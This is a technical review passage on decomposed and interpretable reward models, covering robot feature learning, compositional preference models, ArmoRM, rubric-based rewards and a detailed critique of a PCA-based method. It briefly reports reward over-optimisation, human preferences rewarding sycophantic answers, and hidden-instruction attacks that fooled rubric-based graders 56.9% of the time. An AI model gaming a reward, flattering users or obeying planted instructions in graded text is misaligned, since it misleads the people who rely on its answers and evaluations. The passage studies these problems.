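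On four simulated walking and running tasks, the resulting rewards had 10 to 20 parameters, compared with 609 for neural network rewards, and led to better policies. On the two-legged Walker2d task, the policy scored 3,108, compared with 1,233 for hand-picked features, 1,856 for the better of two neural methods, and 4,242 for the expert. In another task, the learned reward correlated with the true one at 0.78, and changing the weight on forward speed made the robot run faster or slower.

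However, these experts were trained policies, which consistently optimise one fixed reward. The method treats common behaviour as good behaviour, so the reward could include a person's habits as well as their aims. A third-order term in joint speeds is also not easy to understand, even though it is easy to write down.

### Features proposed by language models

A language model can supply both a name and a definition for a missing feature. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ALGAE, a system that alternates between having a language model propose features and fitting their weights to demonstrations. Peng and colleagues report that ALGAE can detect a missing feature and define it without human input. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to mark which parts of the robot's state matter for a given instruction. Across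 simulated preferences over five features, this matched or beat a reward model that took the instruction as an extra input.

A feature list may need existing features broadened or removed as well as new ones added. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses a language model to make all three kinds of edit. Suppose the owner says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The language model checks whether any existing feature covers the complaint. If none does, it names a new one and writes the code to compute it. It then broadens "distance from the laptop" to cover other electronics and removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. FLEX learns the weight of each feature from demonstrations.

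The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a system that starts from an exhaustive list and only removes features, and with a single request to rewrite the list. The scores below come from a simulated navigation task, where 0 is the worst possible path and 1 the best.

| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a broader feature | Needs a removal | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
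| Removal only | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Single request | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The researchers built these scenarios around FLEX's three edits, so methods limited to one edit predictably fell behind. The single request is a fairer comparison, and it also did worse than FLEX. But all the systems used GPT-4o, and a newer model might need less guidance. In longer simulated tasks with a robot arm, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it through five rounds, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. Twelve participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. Against the removal-only system, only the difference on understanding intent was significant.

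FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. Someone who wants the cup kept away from a borrowed laptop, but doesn't care about their own old phone, could end up with a feature that treats both alike. FLEX also uses language only to choose features, so it ignores what an instruction like "Stay even further away from the laptop" implies about a feature's weight.

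### What the teacher has to know

Providing ten traces per feature is manageable for three features but tedious for thirty. Describing a feature in a sentence takes less work, but Peng, Bobu and colleagues point out in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* that what matters to a user may be hard to describe or impossible to specify fully in words. It can be just as hard to demonstrate. The 2022 study by Bobu and colleagues gives the example of comfort, which a person may care about without knowing how to move a robot arm from a more comfortable state to a less comfortable one.

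Most of the user studies didn't test whether people can work out for themselves which feature is missing. The novices who gave feature traces were teaching features that the experimenters had described to them, and FLEX's participants could see the path they were supposed to obtain. The results show only that people can teach a feature once they have it clearly in mind.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, came closer to testing this. In their problem, the feature is already on the list, but the demonstrations give little information about its weight. If the cup's distance from the laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about it or may have been too busy keeping the cup level to control it. Their program looks for features that vary more than they would if someone were controlling them, and prompts the person for new demonstrations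 with a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop".

Twelve people gave new demonstrations to a real robot arm under three conditions. When the robot named the right feature, the learned reward improved by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It got worse by 0.018 when people had no guidance and by 0.016 when they first watched the robot's own attempt. The gain depended on an adjustment to the fitting procedure that made it rely on the new demonstrations mainly for the named feature. Without this adjustment, the reward got worse even when the robot named the feature. With the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing which feature a demonstration was about.

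Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the effort people reported, and only five of the twelve participants preferred it. Another five preferred to watch the robot first, because that gave them a concrete path to fix. But people who watched the robot frequently misidentified the objective it needed help with, even though the experimenters had told everyone all four objectives in advance.

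## How do reward models for language score named attributes?

A robot needs traces or code to learn what "near the laptop" means, but a language model can already apply a phrase such as "easy to read". A designer can therefore ask one to give a text a numerical score for that property. In several decomposed reward models for language, people name the attributes in advance and a model scores them. The designs differ mainly in where the attribute weights come from and in whether every prompt gets the same attributes.

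### Thirteen questions and a logistic regression

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, wrote 13 questions about a reply, such as whether it is factually correct, gives enough detail or is too long. A language model answers each question separately with a number from 1 to 10, where 10 is always best. The reply's length is a fourteenth feature. The researchers rescale every feature to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then use the logistic regression described earlier to fit just 14 weights, one per feature, to preference pairs.

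They tested it with best-of-n sampling, a substitute for reinforcement learning that takes less compute. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the highest-scoring answer is kept. The larger n is, the more this selection favours answers that the reward model overrates.

The first test was whether the result depends on which pairs the model learns from. Two copies of the compositional model, trained on separate sets of 10,000 pairs, gave similar scores to the selected answers even at n = 256, while the scores from two copies of a standard reward model diverged. The compositional models also stayed closer to reference reward models trained on much larger datasets, which suggests that they generalise better.

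Go and colleagues also tested for over-optimisation, where pushing a reward model's score higher stops improving the answers. Measuring this requires a known true reward, so they used a reference model's score. They labelled training pairs with it, trained each kind of reward model on those labels, and checked whether the true score of the selected answers rose with the learned score as n grew. They also had a different language model, Claude 2, compare the best of 16 answers with one picked at random, where a win rate of 0.5 would mean that the selection was no better than picking at random.

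| Reward model | Correlation with true score, chat data | Correlation, Reddit data | Win rate, chat data | Win rate, Reddit data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Features scored by Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Standard model built on Flan-T5-XL | 0.665 | 0.057 | 0.588 | 0.564 |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same network. The GPT-3.5 correlations come from an easier test, because the researchers stopped at n = 16. On the Reddit data, the standard model's score became almost unrelated to the true score, while the compositional model's correlation stayed above 0.9. The win rates are less convincing, because the compositional model has a clear lead on the chat data but its lead on the Reddit data is well within the margin of error.

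It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from splitting the judgement up. When Go and colleagues kept only the question about helpfulness, the win rate on the chat data was 0.707. This retained about three-quarters of the improvement over the standard model, and the remaining difference is about the size of the standard errors. A standard model trained on much more data reached 0.829. Most of the gain in win rate therefore seems to come from using a language model's general knowledge when preference data are scarce. Go and colleagues did not repeat the over-optimisation test with the single question, so the other features may contribute more in that test.

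The fitted weights are easy to inspect but harder to trust, because they can depend on which model scores the features. On the same preference data, readability had a weight of 0.184 when GPT-3.5 scored the features and −0.120 when Flan-T5-XL did. The negative weight would suggest that people dislike readable answers. This is probably the identifiability problem again, since most of the features are positively correlated and small differences in scoring can therefore change the weights the regression returns.

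### A preference model for each principle

Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, used comparisons instead of the scores that Go and colleagues used. GPT-3.5 received two responses and a principle, such as factuality or conciseness, and chose the response that better followed that principle, "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". Williams trained a separate preference model for each of about a dozen principles and combined their scores into a reward for reinforcement learning.

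In 4,238 comparisons, crowdworkers chose Llama 2 7B trained this way far more often than the same model trained with a single preference model. When GPT-4 compared models of several sizes, however, the advantage shrank as the models grew, and Williams suggests that the method may help less for frontier models.

Williams also tried seven aggregation rules, including the weighted sum, the lowest score, the median and a product, and found no clear difference in their results. One likely reason is that many of the principles are correlated. When one response is better on nearly all of them, almost any sensible rule will rank it higher. The win-rate comparison also used only a small model, GPT-2-medium. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that the aggregation rule matters a great deal when a policy trains hard against a rubric.

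Fitting the weighted sum to human preferences gave a negative weight to the principle of avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic response. A developer who doesn't want to reward sycophancy can set the weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new labels. The model then matches the human data slightly less well, but may be closer to what the developer wants.

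### Ratings, a frozen network and a gate

Component scores can also come from datasets of ratings. For HelpSteer, 200 people in the United States rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For UltraFeedback, a larger dataset, GPT-4 rated responses on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave each response an overall score. Converting ratings to preference pairs loses information, because two answers scored 1 and 5 produce the same preference as two scored 2 and 3.

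Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, combined eight datasets, with more than half a million rated examples, into a reward model called ArmoRM. It predicts 19 objectives, including code readability and safety as well as those above. They started from a Llama 3 8B network that other researchers had already trained as an ordinary reward model, and froze it. For each objective i, they fitted a linear reward head on the network's embedding e by choosing the coefficients wᵢ that minimise the average of

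(wᵢ · e − ratingᵢ)²

Each response has ratings for only some objectives, so the calculation skips the missing ratings. With the network frozen, the calculation is 19 separate linear regressions, which an ordinary processor can run. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback each have their own helpfulness objective because different judges rated the two datasets by different rules.

Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity. To avoid rewarding length for its own sake, Wang and colleagues subtracted some of the verbosity score from each:

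rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

Each λᵢ was chosen so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. This correction holds only on average, so length can still raise or lower the score on particular kinds of prompt. If thorough answers tend to be both longer and better, the correction also removes part of the score that reflects real quality.

A small neural network called the gate then sets the weights, using only the embedding of the prompt x. This is a mixture of experts, with the gate as its router. Its 19 weights are never negative and always add up to 1, and the reward is

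R = g₁(x)·r₁′ + g₂(x)·r₂′ + … + g₁₉(x)·r₁₉′

Wang and colleagues trained the gate on about a million preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry model. They wanted safety to count heavily on prompts that could lead to a dangerous answer and hardly at all on maths problems.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The reward model that supplied its frozen network scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. This was a strong result for a model with 8 billion parameters in 2024, but it doesn't show that decomposition caused the improvement. ArmoRM also learned from much additional data, including 80,000 pairs from a dataset on step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning was one of the categories where its score rose most. Wang and colleagues did not report results for a version with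 fixed weights, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

### Why the gate's weights are harder to read

With fixed weights, one list of 19 numbers would show how the model trades off its objectives on every prompt. The gate instead sets the weights for each prompt, using a neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. If the average weight on safety is 0.2, the gate might give safety 0.2 on every prompt, or all the weight on a fifth of prompts and none on the rest. In the second case, safety would have no effect on the reward for any dangerous prompt that the gate misclassified. Printing the weights for a thousand prompts would help an auditor, but nothing in the training keeps the weights steady when a user rewords a question.

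A single weight is also harder to interpret. The weights add up to 1, so safety's weight can fall just because another objective's weight has risen. The weights also affect the penalty for verbosity. Multiplying out the formula shows that the model subtracts the verbosity score multiplied by g₁λ₁ + … + g₁₉λ₁₉, so the penalty changes from prompt to prompt.

For any one prompt, though, the reward is still a weighted sum, so a reader can break it down like the three-feature example at the start. The gate can't make warmth count for less when a response gets facts wrong, because the response isn't one of its inputs.

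### A new list for every prompt

With a rubric, the features themselves can change from prompt to prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a list of criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using a reference answer as a guide. A judging model, which is also a language model, gives each criterion a verdict c of 1 for yes or 0 for no. The reward is a normalised weighted sum:

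r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between long and short rubrics. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls have a weight of 0.9 and are worded so that avoiding the mistake earns the points.

In one example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with only about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. The total weight is 5.3, so an answer that meets every criterion except the safe dose scores 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81. Under the instructions for writing these rubrics, an answer that misses an essential criterion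 is invalid, but missing the safe dose lowers the reward by only about a fifth.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judging model the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10, which worked better than the weighted sum. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 rating without a rubric, this method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test built from clinical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

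A smaller experiment, trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, shows where the improvement came from. All the rubric rows use the overall rating.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
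| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Showing the judging model a reference answer accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the plain rating and the best rubric, and the rubric accounts for the other 4.2. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which probably favours policies trained on rubrics. However, the gain on multiple-choice questions suggests that these policies learned more than how to satisfy a rubric.

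The weights made little difference. Removing the labels that mark criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. The best-performing version is only partly decomposed, because people can read the criteria but not how the judging model combined them.

### Labelling cost, judging errors and coverage

| Design | Labels needed in advance | Work to score one response | Components |
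|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted attributes | Preference pairs; about 500 gave stable scores | 13 questions to a language model | Same list and weights for every prompt |
| One model per principle | A language model's choice on every principle for every pair | One score from each preference model | Same list and weights for every prompt |
| ArmoRM | Over half a million rated examples and about a million pairs | One pass through the network | Same list, changing weights |
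| Rubric with separate verdicts | A rubric for every prompt, usually with a reference answer | One verdict per criterion, 7.5 on average | New list for every prompt |

Rubrics avoid the need for preference pairs, but scoring with them takes a lot of computation. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt during training, which at 7.5 criteria per response means 120 verdicts per prompt. The overall rating needs only 16. Reference answers add work when experts have to write them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that builds the rubric from the prompt alone, without reference answers, and uses short programs to check any hard constraints.

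Mistakes by the judging model also affect the designs differently. If a model scores "specificity" almost at random, Go and colleagues' regression will give that feature a weight near zero, because the scores don't help to predict human choices. A rubric with preset weights doesn't adjust for unreliable scores. In the bicarbonate example, one wrong verdict on an essential criterion changes the reward by 0.19. But regression can't remove a bias that the human judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

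A rubric can make a weak judging model more useful. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, policies trained with rubrics scored 26.7%, against 22.0% with plain ratings. With the 14-billion-parameter version, the scores were almost identical, at 25.0% and 24.9%. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that mid-sized models often struggle to apply complex rubrics. It therefore trains the judging model first, using the median verdict of several frontier models on each criterion as the correct answer.

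A bad rubric can make a judging model less accurate than it would be with no rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, cite an experiment in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a judging benchmark from 55.6% to 42.9%. Judging models can also be manipulated. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that attacks using instructions hidden in an answer succeeded against rubric-based graders 56.9% of the time.

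The main argument for writing a new list of criteria for each prompt is coverage. Gunjal and colleagues used the same four generic criteria, such as correctness and concision, for every prompt and got worse results because these missed what particular questions required. Chen and colleagues describe a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some true reward that has zero correlation with the list's predictions. No fixed list can therefore be relied on for every task, although this is a worst case and real human preferences may not be like it.

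Criteria written for each prompt can have gaps too. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that model-written rubrics miss fine-grained clinical criteria that human experts include. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 difficult comparisons and found a large gap between human-written and model-written rubrics. Chen and colleagues put the average gain in judging accuracy from human-written rubrics at 27%. Model-written rubrics did as well as human ones in the HealthBench table, but the models in that experiment had reference answers to work from, whereas RubricBench uses cases where superficial qualities mislead.

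### Where named attributes stand in 2026

Compositional preference models and ArmoRM are now mainly of historical interest, and most new work on named components concerns rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) covers rubric methods for text, agents, images and audio. Some work also reuses the older attribute datasets. *MatrixReward* (2026) takes 2,560 prompts and their responses from UltraFeedback and has a newer model write three to five weighted criteria for each prompt.

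The way scores are combined has changed much less. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the weighted sum as still the most common aggregation rule, although it lets a policy make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses an even simpler rule that weights all criteria equally, so the reward is the share of criteria that the response passes.

Much recent research is about where the criteria come from. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a rubric writer on human preferences. For long research reports, its rubrics gave better training results than general human-written criteria or rubrics from GPT-5. *DR Tulu* (2025) changes its rubrics during training. One reason to update a rubric is that it stops distinguishing between responses once most of them pass all its criteria. *DR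 Tulu* also lets responses earn half marks on each criterion. Chen and colleagues point out that yes-or-no criteria separate poor answers from acceptable ones better than good answers from excellent ones.

Some evidence suggests that experts judge quality better without a rubric. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising lawyers judged answers that a language model had written at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Their pairwise choices had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order of quality, compared with 0.150 for their rubric scores.

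*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* gives reasons for caution. The three levels differed in every respect at once, which makes an overall comparison easy. Real answers, however, often differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric records this. Nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers either. The two methods can also work together. On US law exams, a judging model that used the rubric to compare answers in pairs did as well as one that graded each answer separately.

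## Can principal component analysis find the components of preference?

In the designs for language described so far, a person or a language model has to name the attributes. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead looked for them in ordinary preference pairs, without ratings or written criteria. They called the result Decomposed Reward Models, but that name would also fit ArmoRM or a rubric, so "the PCA method" is clearer.

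Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises data that have many dimensions. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the principal components.

### From preference pairs to reward heads

The method starts with a frozen language model or reward model that turns each prompt and response into an embedding φ. For each of about 550,000 preference pairs, it subtracts one embedding from the other:

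z = φ(chosen response) − φ(rejected response)

PCA on these differences gives as many components as the embedding has numbers, which is 2,048 for Gemma 2B and 4,096 for Llama 3 8B. Each component w is a list of coefficients, one for each number in the embedding, so it can serve as a reward head that scores a response as w · φ. PCA doesn't fix the sign of a component, because the data vary as much along −w as along w. Luo and colleagues therefore kept 50 components and their opposites, for 100 heads in total. The PCA step takes less than a minute on ordinary processors, whereas training a reward model takes an hour or two on a graphics card.

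To suit a new user, the method needs a few pairs that the user has labelled. It gives head j the weight

kⱼ = exp(−Lⱼ) / (exp(−L₁) + … + exp(−L₁₀₀))

where Lⱼ is the average of −log σ(wⱼ · z) over the user's pairs. The better a head predicts the user's choices, the lower its L and the larger its weight.

Luo and colleagues point out that a combination of all the components can express any linear preference. So can a combination of any complete set of directions, including random ones. PCA is therefore useful here only if its leading components matter more for preference than other directions do, and the paper offers a derivation to connect those components to preference.

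### The missing minus sign

The derivation starts from logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which maximises

J(w) = E[ log σ(w · z) ] − λ‖w‖²

At the maximum the gradient is zero, so E[ (1 − σ(w · z)) z ] = 2λw. For small scores, 1 − σ(x) is close to a straight line. The paper writes this line as ½ + cx and calls c a constant without giving its value. It also assumes that the differences are centred, meaning that they average zero, and so the ½ drops out. This leaves

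c·S·w = 2λw, with S = E[ zzᵀ ]

If c were positive, w would be a principal component. Luo and colleagues describe the link as approximate and say that it doesn't make the two methods equivalent.

But c is −¼, because 1 − σ(x) falls as x rises. The equation is therefore S·w = −8λw, and any nonzero solution would have to be a direction with negative variance. No such direction exists, so the only solution is w = 0. The exact objective has the same solution, because J has a single peak and its gradient at w = 0 is half the average of z, which is zero for centred data. The best reward head therefore gives every response the same score.

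The paper also states a version of the problem that fixes the length of w at 1, which rules out w = 0. Every principal component then satisfies the approximate equation. But for small centred scores, the quantity to maximise is roughly −log 2 − ⅛·wᵀSw, so the first component is the worst choice and the last is the best.

Centring does so much damage because it removes the average difference, m = E[z], which holds most of the information about which responses people preferred. Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a pair changes z to −z but leaves zzᵀ the same, so S would be identical if a coin toss had decided every label. Subtracting m before running PCA only reduces the variation along the direction that separates chosen from rejected responses. This affects the experiments as well as the derivation, because Luo and colleagues used scikit-learn's default settings, which centre the data.

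Without centring, the ½ stays in the equation and the approximate solution is

w = 2(S + 8λI)⁻¹m

where I is the identity matrix. This formula takes the mean difference and plays down the directions in which pairs vary a lot. The result is not in general a principal component. It can coincide with one, but nothing makes that one the first.

### When length comes first

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, length and accuracy, which vary independently. The chosen answer is 3 units longer in half of the pairs and 3 units shorter in the other half. It is 1 unit more accurate in 80% of pairs and 1 unit less accurate in 20%.

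| | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0 | 0.6 |
| Variance after centring | 9 | 0.64 |
| Principal component | First | Second |
| Pairs predicted correctly | 50% | 80% |
| Weight from logistic regression | 0 | 1.39 |

The first component accounts for 93% of the variance but predicts people's choices no better than chance. Logistic regression gives length a weight of 0 and accuracy a weight of 1.39. The approximate formula, with no penalty, also gives length a weight of 0 and gives accuracy a similar weight of 1.2.

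The order of the components depends on the units. If length is measured in units ten times larger, its variance falls to 0.09 and accuracy becomes the first component. In a language model's embedding, the scale comes from training rather than anyone's choice of units. Training determines how far apart the network places responses that differ in accuracy, tone or subject.

The same problem arises in steering, where researchers add a fixed vector to a language model's internal embeddings to make some behaviour more likely. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) calculated such vectors from pairs of responses with and without the behaviour. The mean difference worked better than the first principal component of the differences in all seven of their multiple-choice tests. It scored 90% against 68% on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and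 80% against 32% on self-awareness. For corrigibility, the component was nearly at right angles to the direction that separated the two kinds of response. Im and Li also consider an ideal case in which every pair differs by the same vector. The mean difference then recovers that vector exactly, but PCA finds no variation among the differences.

PCA can keep the mean difference if half of the pairs are reversed first, because the reversed and unreversed differences then roughly cancel and centring removes almost nothing. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) does this with pairs of fast and slow solutions to maths problems, then uses the labels to set the component's sign. This method suits pairs that differ mainly in one intended respect. It wouldn't help in the example above, where it would raise accuracy's variance from 0.64 to 1, still far below 9.

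### How a few labelled pairs bring the preference back

The PCA method can still work, because its components are only candidates until the user's labelled pairs determine the weights. For any head w and its opposite, the losses differ by

L(−w) − L(w) = w · m_user

where m_user is the average difference between the user's chosen and rejected responses. A head therefore outweighs its opposite exactly when the user's choices, on average, point in its direction. If the scores are small, the combined reward is roughly the user's own mean difference, minus whatever lies outside the 50 components. The adaptation step brings back the kind of information that centring removed.

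The length and accuracy example has four heads, which favour longer, shorter, more accurate and less accurate answers. With many typical labelled pairs and no rescaling of the features, their weights are 0.16, 0.16, 0.44 and 0.24. The two length heads cancel, and the two accuracy heads leave a net weight of 0.20 on accuracy, so the combined reward is right 80% of the time.

With only five labelled pairs, length can't cancel exactly. If the chosen answer is longer in three of them and more accurate in four, the net weights are 0.09 on length and 0.20 on accuracy. A length difference of 3 then changes the reward by 0.28 and an accuracy difference of 1 changes it by 0.20, so the longer answer always gets the higher reward. Luo and colleagues normalise the features using the labelled pairs to stop large-scale features from dominating the loss, which should make this kind of error less likely.

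The PCA method adapts its weighting rule from HyRe, which *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) introduced for a set of trained reward heads. HyRe adds up each head's errors over the labelled pairs, so the weight concentrates on the best heads as examples accumulate. The PCA method averages the loss instead, so its weights stay spread across many heads however many pairs the user labels.

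Lee and colleagues also found that counting wrong predictions worked better than the logarithmic loss that the PCA method uses. With ten examples from a set of questions that a model should decline to answer, counting errors gave 71% accuracy and the logarithmic loss gave 62%. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so one mislabelled pair can almost eliminate a good head. Averaging and normalising probably reduce this problem for the PCA method, but Luo and colleagues did not report a comparison.

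Reweighting also can't capture a user's preference if no combination of the 50 components expresses it, even with more labelled pairs.

### What random heads explain

The main test used RPR (Reasonable Preference Reversal), a set of preference pairs sorted by criterion. Luo and colleagues selected five categories, including humour and scientific rigour, with more than 80 pairs in each, and gave the method five labelled pairs per category. They also ran it on RewardBench with 15 per category. The embeddings came from versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B already trained as reward models.

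The comparisons included a single trained head, a trained ensemble like the one in HyRe, and two sets of 100 heads with random coefficients. All except the single head used the labelled pairs to reweight their heads. Each score is the share of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over categories.

| Reward heads | Gemma, RPR | Llama, RPR | Gemma, RewardBench | Llama, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
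| Single trained head | 0.714 | 0.844 | 0.733 | 0.871 |
| Trained ensemble | 0.721 | 0.832 | 0.740 | 0.873 |
| Random, uniform | 0.848 | 0.823 | 0.787 | 0.857 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.771 | 0.875 | 0.786 | 0.868 |
| PCA method | 0.900 | 0.931 | 0.814 | 0.885 |

The PCA method has the highest average in every column, but its lead over the single head comes partly from the labelled pairs, which the single head does not use. Random heads show how much of this improvement is possible with the pairs but without PCA. On RPR with Gemma, the better random set improves on the single head by 0.134, about 72% of the PCA method's 0.186. With Llama, it improves by 0.031, about 36% of the PCA method's 0.087.

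Random heads can do this because reweighting gives more weight to whichever directions agree with the labels. PCA adds about another 0.05 with both models. That is about two to three times the variation between different samples of five labelled pairs, so the components do seem to be better candidates than random directions. The size of PCA's lead depends on the type of random head, since on RPR the uniform heads do better with Gemma and the Gaussian heads do better with Llama. Luo and colleagues did not compare the PCA method with the plain mean difference of the same five pairs, which needs no components and would be a more demanding test.

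The trained ensemble is a weak baseline here. Its scores did not change across 20 different samples of labelled pairs, which suggests that its heads had become almost identical, so reweighting them made no difference. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, ten labelled examples per category raised an ensemble's RewardBench score from 87.1% to 89.7%.

On RewardBench with Llama, the PCA method's gain over the single head is only 0.014, about the same as the variation between samples. All of it comes from the Chat Hard category, where accuracy rises from 0.684 to 0.755. The other three categories get slightly worse.

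Another test used embeddings from Gemma 2 9B, a chat model not trained as a reward model. On RPR, the PCA method scored 0.796, a single head 0.746 and random heads 0.630. On RewardBench, the scores were 0.830, 0.759 and 0.770, respectively. This is better evidence for PCA, because random heads gained little or nothing from the labelled pairs. The paper's text reports improvements over the single head of 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on RPR, but these are the improvements over random heads. The improvements over the single head are 9.4% and 6.7%.

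### Five examples of a known category

The labelled pairs came from the test data for each category. Five pairs are less than 6% of an RPR category, so they couldn't explain the gain with Gemma even if they also counted towards the score. The test is easy because every labelled pair illustrates the criterion about to be tested. A real user's first five choices might concern a recipe, a cover letter and some Python code, with a different consideration deciding each one.

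The score of 0.900 therefore measures how quickly the method can pick up a criterion from clean examples, not how well it would adapt to a person, whose preferences usually involve several criteria. Results were unstable with only three labelled pairs, and using fewer heads sometimes helped. This makes sense if the adapted reward is close to a mean difference, since extra directions add noise when the sample is tiny. On RewardBench, accuracy levelled off at about 15 pairs, and using more than 100 heads improved it little.

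### Does any head measure humour?

Luo and colleagues also tested the heads one at a time and reported the best of 100 for each category. With Gemma, head 9 ranked 96.4% of the humour pairs correctly, compared with 69.0% for the single trained head. Head 12 was best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues take these results as evidence that the heads capture diverse and interpretable preferences.

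Picking the best head on the test data inflates its score. If 100 heads guessed at random on 80 pairs, the best would be right about 64% of the time. Luck can't explain a score of 96.4%, but smaller advantages are less certain. For scientific rigour, the best head only equalled the single head. Choosing the head on half of the pairs and scoring it on the other half would remove this bias.

Even if the 96.4% figure is genuine, it would show only that head 9 predicts choices in the humour category, not that it detects humour. The same head tied for best on user-friendliness, so it may respond to an informal tone that is preferred in both categories. Luo and colleagues say in their limitations that they did not manually examine each head to identify the preference it represents, because there were thousands of them.

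There is also a mathematical reason to expect mixed heads. Principal components must be at right angles and uncorrelated, but the qualities people care about often go together. If accuracy and detail vary equally and tend to rise together, the first component is their sum and the second is their difference, and neither matches a quality that people would name. Sparse autoencoders don't require right angles, and they learn a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once.

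The first head usually had the highest overall accuracy, and with Gemma it scored slightly higher than the trained head on RewardBench (0.735 against 0.733). Luo and colleagues see this as support for their derivation. A simpler explanation is that these embeddings came from reward models. Training a network to separate good responses from bad ones probably spreads its embeddings along a good-to-bad direction, which PCA then finds.

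The weights on the heads can be informative even if the heads have no names. Luo and colleagues correlated the weights that different test categories received. Storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with both humour and linguistic creativity, which suggests that a benchmark may not need all three. Scientific rigour correlated at −0.35 with storytelling. The pairs don't record who made each choice, so PCA can't separate disagreements between people from other variation. Methods that use rater identities can look for those disagreements directly.

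### Named directions against principal components

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested PCA on individual people's choices. About 450 people each made 20 choices between responses to moral dilemmas, and another 449 chose between films. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, using only ten directions in the embedding space. They compared the first ten principal components with ten random directions and with ten that a language model had named.

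To find the named directions, the method has a language model list reasons for choosing each option, group them into themes such as "privacy" or "emotional depth", and compare options on each theme. Regression then finds the direction in the embedding that best predicts each theme's scores. PCA's directions predicted people's choices better than random directions did. The named directions predicted choices better than PCA's on the dilemmas and about as well on the films, even though they captured only 58% and 47% as much of the variance, respectively.

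PCA had a different role here than in the derivation by Luo and colleagues. It used no preference labels and only narrowed the search, and each person's own choices then determined the weights. The result supports using PCA to narrow the search, but it also shows that a feature can matter a great deal to people without accounting for much of the variance.

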